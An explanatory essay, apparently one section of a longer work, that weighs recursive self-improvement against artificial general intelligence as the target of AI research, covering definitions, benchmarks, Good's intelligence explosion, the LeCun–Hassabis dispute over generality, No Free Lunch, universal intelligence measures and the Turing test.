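# Recursive self-improvement or artificial general intelligence as the target of AI research: the arguments and the evidence

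## What the two targets are and what it means to choose between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability, by most definitions enough to match people across most cognitive tasks or most paid work. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement raises the capacity to make the next one. Computer scientists have pursued AGI under that name since about 2000. The theory of RSI is older, but large AI companies began to talk publicly about working towards it only in 2026.

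AGI is a level of ability defined by comparison with people, and RSI needs no such comparison. A system that could do nothing except AI research might drive RSI. Conversely, a system could match the typical adult at most mental work and still be a poor AI researcher, as the typical adult would be. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, put AGI at roughly the median human level. They still think it plausible that such systems would matter for AI research, because a company could run a great many copies at high speed.

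### Three ways of defining AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. In an interview for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. Either way, the term only had to mark a contrast with "narrow" AI, so it didn't need an exact definition.

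Exact definitions came later, and most belong to one of three families. One family compares AI with human cognition. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require that a system "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They borrow a model of the mind from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. The model divides general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and they adapt existing human tests to each.

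Economic definitions of AGI are based on work instead. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, points out that this wording leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring human-level AI and that their scores do not directly predict automation.

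A third group of definitions is based on the ability to learn. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, describes AGI as "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". On this view, a machine that knew little but picked up unfamiliar games after a few tries could be closer to AGI than one that knew the contents of every profession's textbooks.

Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they do, because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only the definition based on task performance supported the claim. The psychometric and learning-based definitions did not, nor did one that ranks systems by levels of capability, and the economic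 definition gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more a worked example than a measurement. Still, it suggests that more capable systems are unlikely to settle the argument by themselves, since the parties count different things as achievement. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) instead sorts the definitions into four families, including plain lists of capabilities, and finds none of them usable alone.

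Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, explains why this mattered less in the past. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which was good enough as a direction while AI was far from all of them. If AI's abilities had risen evenly, systems might also have met the various definitions at about the same time. Instead, progress has been "jagged", with systems excellent at some things and weak at others, so serious people have announced that AGI has arrived while others still think it is a decade or more away.

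### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to check whether a system meets a definition. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare AI systems. A score of 80 percent means little by itself, so the makers of a benchmark often give the same tasks to people, whose performance is called the human baseline.

Definitions of AGI that compare a system with humans differ on which humans they mean. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that the definitions from Microsoft and OpenAI could refer to the best human at each task, a randomly chosen one, or an average over all humanity. Other definitions are more specific. Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels begins with the unskilled adult, Genewein and colleagues use the median human, Hendrycks and colleagues use the well-educated individual, and one definition in the RAND survey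 requires parity with top professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A program that translates better than most bilingual people but worse than a good literary translator would pass or fail depending only on which people it is compared with. Whether any human baseline is a sound measure of *general* ability is a separate dispute.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If three systems score 97, 98 and 98 out of 100, the gap may reflect little more than mistakes in the answer key. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They also warn of contamination, where test questions leak into the training data.

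A high score may therefore mean that AI has mastered the ability in question, or that the test measured something narrower than its makers intended. Mitchell points out that a machine that passes an exam written for people may still be unable to do what a person with the same score could do. "It's really hard to know that we're measuring [what] we care about," the Stanford computer scientist Amelia Hardy says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Switching to RSI would not solve this problem, since researchers have begun to build benchmarks for self-improvement too.

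### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument behind RSI goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then a more expensive one with that of a baby, and soon one with that of "the baby Newton". People could then teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow.

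Good's famous version of the idea dates from 1965, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes its central passage. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. An extract on the e-book service Bookmate includes this condition.

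Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, but not that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It doesn't settle how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to design. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, but the total gain never reaches twenty points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term RSI, later recast Good's idea as a question about growth rates, asking how much further ability a system gains by reinvesting the ability it already has.

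Good's machine also starts out better than any human at every intellectual task, so in his argument superhuman general intelligence comes first and self-improvement follows from it. Present-day arguments about RSI require only that AI be good at AI research. RSI then no longer has to come after AGI, which makes it a possible alternative target.

### A program that rewrites itself, or a laboratory that automates its research

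In its narrow sense, RSI means a program that changes its own code, tools or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). According to *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), the system must help modify itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version for both its ordinary work and the next round of improvement.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scale of self-improvement that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. The lowest and easiest level is self-modification alone, as in a computer virus that keeps altering its code without working any better. "Weak" recursive self-improvement (RSI) raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns; an example is software that searches through possible designs for a neural network. "Strong" RSI, the hardest level, improves the system's ability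 to improve, and no deployed system has convincingly reached it.

The broad sense of RSI describes an organisation in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers: they write training code and plan, run and interpret experiments. The product is a successor model, and no program has to edit itself. Definitions within this broad sense differ considerably in how much of the work AI must do. Sarma and colleagues use RSI to mean automating all or nearly all of AI research and development. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses it for AI systems that "help train their successors", which is a much smaller contribution.

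Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. Genewein and colleagues take it to mean only that the process refers back to itself, and say "recursive auto-improvement" would do as well. They also include routes to improvement other than code and chip designs. AI can produce better training data, as AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go with its underlying design unchanged. Groups of AI agents might also specialise and put the effort they save into further specialisation.

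Most published work studies something much more limited than Good's idea. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. A human usually audits the results. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended RSI" for systems that also rewrite the standard by which they judge improvement.

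The term is loose enough that two companies can describe similar technology in opposite ways. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic wrote that RSI systems did not yet exist but might arrive before most institutions were ready. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant AI that speeds up research and Anthropic meant AI that carries it out.

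### Goal, milestone and threshold

A target may be a goal that researchers work towards, a milestone that forecasters try to date, or a threshold that triggers a rule. These uses require different degrees of precision. A research goal can stay vague as long as it guides people in a useful direction. Forecasters need an event they can recognise, so prediction platforms have to write down concrete conditions for "reaching AGI", which Sarma and colleagues note narrows the concept. A threshold needs a yes-or-no answer that people with money or legal duties at stake will accept.

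OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show how a concept can work well as a goal and badly as a contract term. AGI served OpenAI as a goal for years because its staff could build larger and more capable models without agreeing on what "most economically valuable work" covers. But the company also wrote AGI into its contract with Microsoft, its main investor, whose exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to last until AGI arrived. Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The partners also set calendar dates, which made the contract depend less on anyone deciding what AGI is. Microsoft's rights to research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, according to the text that Willison reproduces. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models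 built after AGI.

RSI also fits the three roles unevenly. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, two of its researchers say they care about RSI because they want to forecast capabilities, and in particular to know whether progress will accelerate. They are interested in RSI as a milestone, and someone can share that interest and still think that no laboratory should make RSI its goal. Similarly, choosing AGI as a goal doesn't commit anyone to using it as a legal trigger.

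### The positions, and the evidence that bears on them

By mid-2026 commentators had begun to describe RSI as AGI's successor. After Anthropic published figures on how much AI had raised its engineers' output, the education company DeepLearning.AI ran an article headlined *RSI Is the New AGI*. The Information, a technology news site, used the same phrase that summer and called RSI the industry's next goalpost. It also reported that Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, had called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending. In September Willison wrote of OpenAI and RSI, "I think it's their new AGI". Such comments are evidence of fashion and of what investors want to hear, but not of whether RSI is the better target.

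Hendrycks and colleagues would keep AGI but define it in enough detail to measure. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general and that AGI should be replaced with a goal that rewards rapid adaptation to new tasks. Sarma and colleagues still use AGI as a forecasting term, but they regard AI's acceleration of AI research as the leading indicator of rapid gains in capability, which is the argument for watching RSI. The DeepLearning.AI article considers both AGI and RSI distant and argues that regulators should focus on dangerous applications instead. Toner would also drop the word AGI, but rather than propose a single replacement, she would have people name the specific event they expect, such as fully automated AI research.

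There are several kinds of evidence for and against these positions. Conceptual argument can expose an inconsistent definition or a missing premise, as with Good's "unquestionably", but it cannot establish what AI will do. The history of earlier tests shows whether measures based on human ability remained meaningful after machines passed them. Benchmark scores allow a fair comparison on stated tasks, but support wider claims only as far as those tasks resemble the ability in question.

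Mathematical models of RSI show when self-improvement would speed up and when it would fade, given assumptions about how research effort turns into better AI. Researchers then have to measure the quantities in those models. Experiments can test whether a system improves itself or completes a piece of research unaided, though on a far smaller scale than a leading laboratory's work. Observation inside the companies gives the most direct view of the process, but outsiders see only what the laboratories choose to publish. Chen and colleagues warn that this selective publication hides the most about the most advanced work.

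Forecasts about both targets record what informed people expect. Some early ones were far too optimistic. In 1970, according to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car. Most current forecasts concern dates still to come, so nobody can yet say how accurate they are. Finally, companies and governments have already built rules and research programmes on each target, and these show whether people can apply the concept when decisions depend on it.

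## Is human intelligence a sound measure of generality?

In October 2024 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an audience at Columbia University that he hated the term AGI and that "humans are highly specialized" (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). In December 2025 he called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Two months later LeCun set out his argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv.

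If LeCun is right, matching human intelligence is a poor measure of generality, and most definitions of AGI describe something narrower than the name suggests. That would favour a target such as RSI, which doesn't depend on a comparison with humans. If he is right only about the word "general", his argument gives little reason to change targets.

### The case against the human yardstick

Goldfeder and colleagues state a list of positions rather than a proof. Arranged as an argument, their case runs roughly as follows:

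1. An ability is general only if it extends across possible tasks at large, and not just across the tasks its owner happens to be good at.
2. Evolution shaped human minds for the tasks on which survival depended.
3. Outside that range people do badly, and even the most gifted and best-trained person does badly by any standard that isn't human.
4. People cannot easily notice the tasks they are unable to do, so feeling general is no evidence of being general.
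5. Human intelligence is therefore specialised.
6. A definition of AGI that takes human ability as its standard of generality is therefore inconsistent, and it leaves out useful things that people cannot do.

The argument that evolution specialised human intelligence relies mainly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, have been hard to automate, while some tasks they find hard, such as chess, have been much easier. On this view, a skill feels effortless because survival depended on it, not because it is simple. The paradox is good evidence that human effort is a poor guide to a task's difficulty, but weaker evidence that human abilities are narrow, since people can both walk and play chess.

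Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, but Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he is not good at chess compared with a computer. They say that calling him good only means he is much better than other people, who are bad at it. On the podcast, LeCun explained that the brain has too little memory to search through the tree of possible moves.

But losing to a specialist doesn't show that the loser is a specialist too. A decathlete loses to the best sprinter and the best javelin thrower. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) used chess to argue nearly the opposite, that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten him, would be useless until engineers rebuilt it.

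*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives better evidence that human intelligence is specialised. When people are given a map with a few points and asked for the shortest route through all of them, they quickly come close to the best answer, mostly by eye. When asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than a very simple rule that picks the farthest point each time. The tasks differ only in their goal, and only the first goal is something a navigating animal needs. People also do well at packing and navigation puzzles in two dimensions, do worse in three, and can hardly solve them in four.

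Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. Athletes who do well at one sport tend to do well at others, so a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness from their results. That factor would not show that a fit person can cope with every physical environment, including the surface of Venus. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. But the tests include only tasks that people can do, so *g* cannot show how far human ability extends beyond those tasks. This gives some support to the premise about blind spots, which is otherwise hard to test.

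Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a useful definition of the field's goal must be feasible, meaning that a system could in principle meet it; internally consistent, so that a definition of generality describes something that really is general; and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They reject all of the best-known definitions on these grounds. The standard of a well-educated adult, used by Hendrycks and colleagues, is inconsistent because such an adult isn't general. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" isn't assessable because a tester would need an ever-growing set of tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure isn't feasible because it covers every environment a computer could simulate.

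The objection about consistency is largely about wording. Renaming the target "human-level AI" answers it, and Hendrycks and colleagues already say that they measure human-level AI. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name of a field's goal matters, because the belief that people are general has led researchers to define success as imitating people. That is a reason to want a wider goal, but it doesn't show that a human-level goal contradicts itself.

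### The No Free Lunch theorem and the number of possible tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues support the objection about feasibility with the No Free Lunch theorem, a family of results that David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for learners that must sort examples into two classes. Averaged over all possible problems of this kind, every learner gets exactly 50 percent of unseen examples right.

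If every possible problem is equally likely, no learner can predict unseen answers better than chance. Suppose each example consists of two yes-or-no facts, so that only four examples exist. A problem assigns an answer, 0 or 1, to each example, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible problems. A learner sees the answers to three examples and must predict the fourth. Exactly two of the 16 problems fit those three answers, one with 0 as the missing answer and one with 1. Since the two are equally likely, any guess is right half the time. The same reasoning applies to larger cases.

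The same arithmetic shows how many tasks a learner cannot represent. With *n* yes-or-no inputs there are 2^*n* possible examples, and so 2^(2^*n*) ways of answering yes or no to each of them, called Boolean functions. For six inputs that is 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A learner with *k* bits of memory has at most 2^*k* states, so it can represent at most 2^*k* functions.

For six binary inputs, 64 bits are enough to represent any function, and each further input doubles the number of bits needed. A ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels has 100 inputs, so a learner would need about 1.3 × 10^30 bits to be able to represent every function of it. With 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, the fraction of functions it could represent, written as a decimal, would have more than 10^29 zeros before the first nonzero digit. This is what Goldfeder and colleagues mean when they write that people can represent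 only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions.

The count is correct, but it applies to every finite system. An AI far more capable than any person would also represent almost none of the functions, so the count cannot show that human intelligence is an unusually narrow standard.

Nearly all of the functions are also worthless to a learner. A function's answers can be written as a string of bits, which a shorter computer program can sometimes produce. Goldblum and colleagues give a bound showing that at most about one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. The rest have almost no pattern, so the answers a learner has seen are of little help in predicting the others.

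The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that all problems are equally likely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption "misguided" for real situations, and notes that accepting it would mean regarding all general learning as futile. Goldblum and colleagues tested the assumption by taking tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, reshaping them to look like pictures, and giving them to neural networks designed for images. The networks still found enough structure to predict much better than chance, which would be extremely unlikely if real problems were drawn uniformly at random.

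Goldfeder and colleagues also offer an informal version of the theorem: a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This argument holds only if effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but warn that tasks can also interfere with one another. Their best example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed and trained solely to predict protein structures.

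The image networks show that one kind of learner can be useful in many fields, even though a specialist can do better in its own field, as AlphaFold does. The No Free Lunch theorem rules out a learner that is best at everything, but it doesn't determine how much a single learner can do across the tasks that actually arise.

### Hassabis's reply, and LeCun's answer

Hassabis accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. By "general" he meant that, given enough time, memory and data, a system could in theory learn anything computable. In this respect, he wrote, human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) are both approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out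 any procedure a computer can.

He also used the chess example to support his own side. Carlsen may not play perfectly, since he has finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk endorsed the reply, saying "Demis is right."

LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about words, and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that he conceded the brain is Turing complete in theory, but argued that it is hopelessly inefficient at most computations and that efficiency is what matters under real constraints. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat this argument and include limited attention among the constraints. They also deny confusing the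 two ideas, because they think people have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task.

LeCun has the stronger argument about Turing machines. A person with a pencil and endless paper could work through a chess program's instructions by hand, but a single move might take more than a lifetime. Almost any programmable device would count as general in this sense if it had unlimited memory. Hassabis himself seems to use a more practical standard of breadth when he judges AI. In his post, he gave foundation models the same theoretical status as brains, yet a month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

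His point about invention is stronger, and it doesn't depend on Turing machines. People do well at many things that evolution cannot have selected for. Chollet agrees with LeCun that human minds are specialised, but he also finds this breadth striking, and explains it by supposing that evolution favoured adaptability itself. A defender of LeCun could answer that people would be expected to do well at chess and mathematics, because they invented both to suit their own minds. That cannot explain all of the breadth, since people have also made progress on quantum physics and the chemistry of disease, which nobody designed to suit human minds.

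A further difficulty is that no individual could have built the Boeing 747. Chollet notes that people who pool their efforts or use tools become more general than any one of them, though still far from universal. Genewein and colleagues point out that human performance therefore changes with the group and its tools. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. To avoid this, they compare AGI with the people of today, and superintelligence with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010. These choices make human performance usable as a measure, but they also show that "human level" has no natural fixed value.

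### Weighting tasks by their simplicity

If counting every possible task equally is a mistake, one remedy is to give some tasks more weight than others without asking which ones people care about. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does this. They began with experts' informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one idea: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

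Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which might be a game, a maze or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the score.

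A learner can then earn most of the possible score by mastering a tiny fraction of the environments. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two environments with a complexity of 2 bits, four with 4 bits, eight with 6 bits, and so on up to 80 bits, or about 2.2 trillion in total. The first group carries half of the total weight, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. A learner that gets full marks in every environment of up to 20 bits, and nothing elsewhere, has mastered only 2,046 environments, about one in a billion, but earns 99.9 percent of the possible score. If it had mastered 2,046 of the 80-bit environments instead, its score would be almost zero.

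In Legg and Hutter's actual measure, the weights fall off much more slowly than this, but the same principle holds. The infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, so some finite list of environments must account for 99 percent of it. Legg and Hutter reject the claim that the No Free Lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible, because the theorem assumes equal weights and their measure uses unequal ones.

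Their measure also gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude learner that remembers which action brought reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher because this strategy works in many environments.

Existing neural networks also seem to be biased towards simple patterns. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. It could represent almost all of the 2^128 possible functions, but the functions that random parameters produced most often were all simple. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes, however, that this bias breaks down under some unusual settings.

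This undermines the argument from counting, but it doesn't make people the standard of generality. Legg and Hutter describe the human brain as "quite specialised", because much of it processes information from the human senses. They suspect that people might not score especially well against some learning algorithms, and say that only experiments could settle the question.

Their measure also involves an arbitrary choice, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the "reference machine". Switching machines changes an environment's complexity by a limited number of bits. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters when compressing a long file, but complexity is an exponent in the measure's weights, so the same difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*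 (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", because an awkward choice of machine can favour almost any behaviour. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects the preference for simplicity behind the weights.

There is also the practical obstacle that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tries to build a usable test from approximations, and acknowledges that doing so "is not straightforward".

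Even an agent with a perfect score on Legg and Hutter's measure might not be what anyone wants. AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises the measure, starts with no particular knowledge of Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, although an ordinary self-driving system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, agree that a specialised system may beat AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI wins only when the set is broad enough. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest restricting the set to tasks of "current and future human interest", which would bring human concerns back into a measure designed to exclude them.

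### Why human ability may still be a useful reference

Chollet accepts most of the case against human generality and agrees that AGI in an absolute sense is an unsound goal, but he argues that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate" but "necessary". He reasons that if every intelligence has a limited scope, then anyone who wants to measure one has to choose a scope first, and the tasks that matter to people are the only ones that researchers can currently explore and assess in any depth. Goldfeder and colleagues call the phrase "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms, but people often use "general" this way, as when they call a hospital that treats only humans a general hospital.

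People are also the only example of broad ability on which nearly everyone agrees. Most researchers would reject a test of general intelligence on which houseflies beat physicists, so they already use the human example to judge which measures are believable. Legg and Hutter, for example, derived their formula from definitions of *human* intelligence, then removed every mention of people.

Even if people are used to choose the tasks, the same performance may be weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI had arrived, partly because people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models already provide (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Chollet had explained in 2019 why that might be reasonable. Nobody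 is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, probably using abilities that would help with many other things. A chess program's skill may come from its engineers' rules or from millions of practice games, so an observer can infer much less from it about what else the program could learn.

Another argument for measuring machines against humans is economic and does not depend on generality. An employer deciding whether to use a machine compares it with the person who would otherwise do the work. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to perform "the tasks for which humans get paid". This is a reasonable standard for questions about jobs and wages, although cost and reliability matter as much as ability.

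However, the labour argument applies to one occupation at a time. It would justify asking when AI can replace translators, accountants or AI researchers, which could happen at different times. People who watch for RSI care mainly about AI researchers, so they can compare AI with that group alone, without considering general intelligence.

### Whether Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence avoids the problem

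Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. A system with SAI can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. The definition doesn't require a particular design, but they think it favours self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, and world models, which predict the consequences of actions.

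The definition still begins with a list of tasks that humans can do. Showing that a system exceeds people at these tasks requires measuring how well people do them, so human baselines remain. The bar is also higher than in most definitions of AGI, because the system must surpass people rather than match them. A system with SAI that had finished adapting would satisfy nearly every human-level definition that Goldfeder and colleagues reject. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* noticed a similar problem in LeCun's own views. LeCun denies that there is such a thing as AGI, but expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", which most people would call AGI.

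The clause about tasks outside the human domain widens the goal, which is an improvement for anyone worried that AGI is too modest. Under SAI, the ability to predict the behaviour of thousands of interacting genes would count even if no person could ever do it. But the clause covers only tasks that have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, and elsewhere write of tasks with "human utility". All of these depend on what people want, so SAI still uses human interests to decide which tasks count, even though it no longer uses human ability.

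SAI's emphasis on learning also helps it less than its inventors suggest. They say it avoids the problem of feasibility because it requires a system to adapt to tasks rather than perform them all from the start. But the No Free Lunch theorem is about learners, so it applies directly to adaptation. SAI is feasible because it covers a limited range of tasks with some structure in common, and human-level AGI is feasible for the same reason.

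The goal is also in some tension with the praise of specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. They may well be right about the finished systems, but something has to be able to become either one, and a learner that can specialize in any important task is what many people would call general.

Chollet's definition is the closest to SAI, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, and it is more careful about measurement. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knew or had built in at the start), its experience, and how far the test differs from what it has practised. His formal version separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces for a particular task. For example, a training algorithm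 for video games is a learner, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program. Intelligence is a property of the learner, so even an excellent skill program may be very weak evidence of it.

These allowances matter because developers can otherwise produce skill at a task by supplying more training data. Chollet imagines a huge lookup table that pairs situations in a video game with good responses, and handles each new situation by using the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, it could play superbly and still be useless at any other game. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

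Raw speed of adaptation, the measure proposed for SAI, doesn't guard against this, because a system that had already practised a task in training would seem to pick it up instantly. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency under realistic limits on resources, but they give no method for subtracting what the system already knew.

Chollet's approach also has gaps. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it, since an experienced doctor who no longer learns new skills quickly still seems intelligent. LeCun has moved close to Chollet's view. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he argues that intelligence shows in how a system handles new problems without prior training, rather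 than in its stock of knowledge.

The two still disagree about using people as a benchmark. Goldfeder and colleagues accept human performance as an early reference point, but think that relying on it will confine AI to human tasks and human limits. Chollet wants to compare people and machines on equal terms. He therefore proposed tests that assume only what developmental psychologists believe infants know: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. The tests must also be new to both the system and its developers, so that neither can prepare for them. He built the first ARC puzzles to meet these conditions.

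## How tests for general intelligence were proposed, passed and replaced

Chollet's puzzles joined a series of tests that began in 1950. Researchers would propose a task that seemed to require general intelligence, a machine would learn to do it, and experts would conclude that the task had required something less. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines meet the old definition, to keep humanity special. A more charitable explanation is that the tests were poor proxies for general intelligence, and that this became obvious only when machines passed them.

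If people keep raising the standard for AGI out of pride, AI may already have met any reasonable version of it, and forecasters who wait for general agreement that AGI has arrived may wait forever. But the tests may instead have been too easy, in which case AGI may still be a sound goal that only needs better tests.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his "imitation game" in 1950 as a way to decide whether machines could be called intelligent. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, which both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing thought the test very broad, because an interrogator could ask about almost anything people do. He argued that if nobody could tell the two apart, there would be no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

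Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, tracked how language models came to pass the Turing test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 with its best prompt convinced interrogators that it was human in 49.7 percent of games, while human participants did so in 66 percent. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the rates were 54 percent for GPT-4 and 67 percent for people. The 2024 experiment used an easier version of the game, in which the interrogator talks to one partner, with no one to compare.

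*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) compared several systems over 1,023 games, using the standard three-party format with a five-minute limit. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, interrogators picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, far more often than the real person. Without the persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, which suggests that they were not just guessing.

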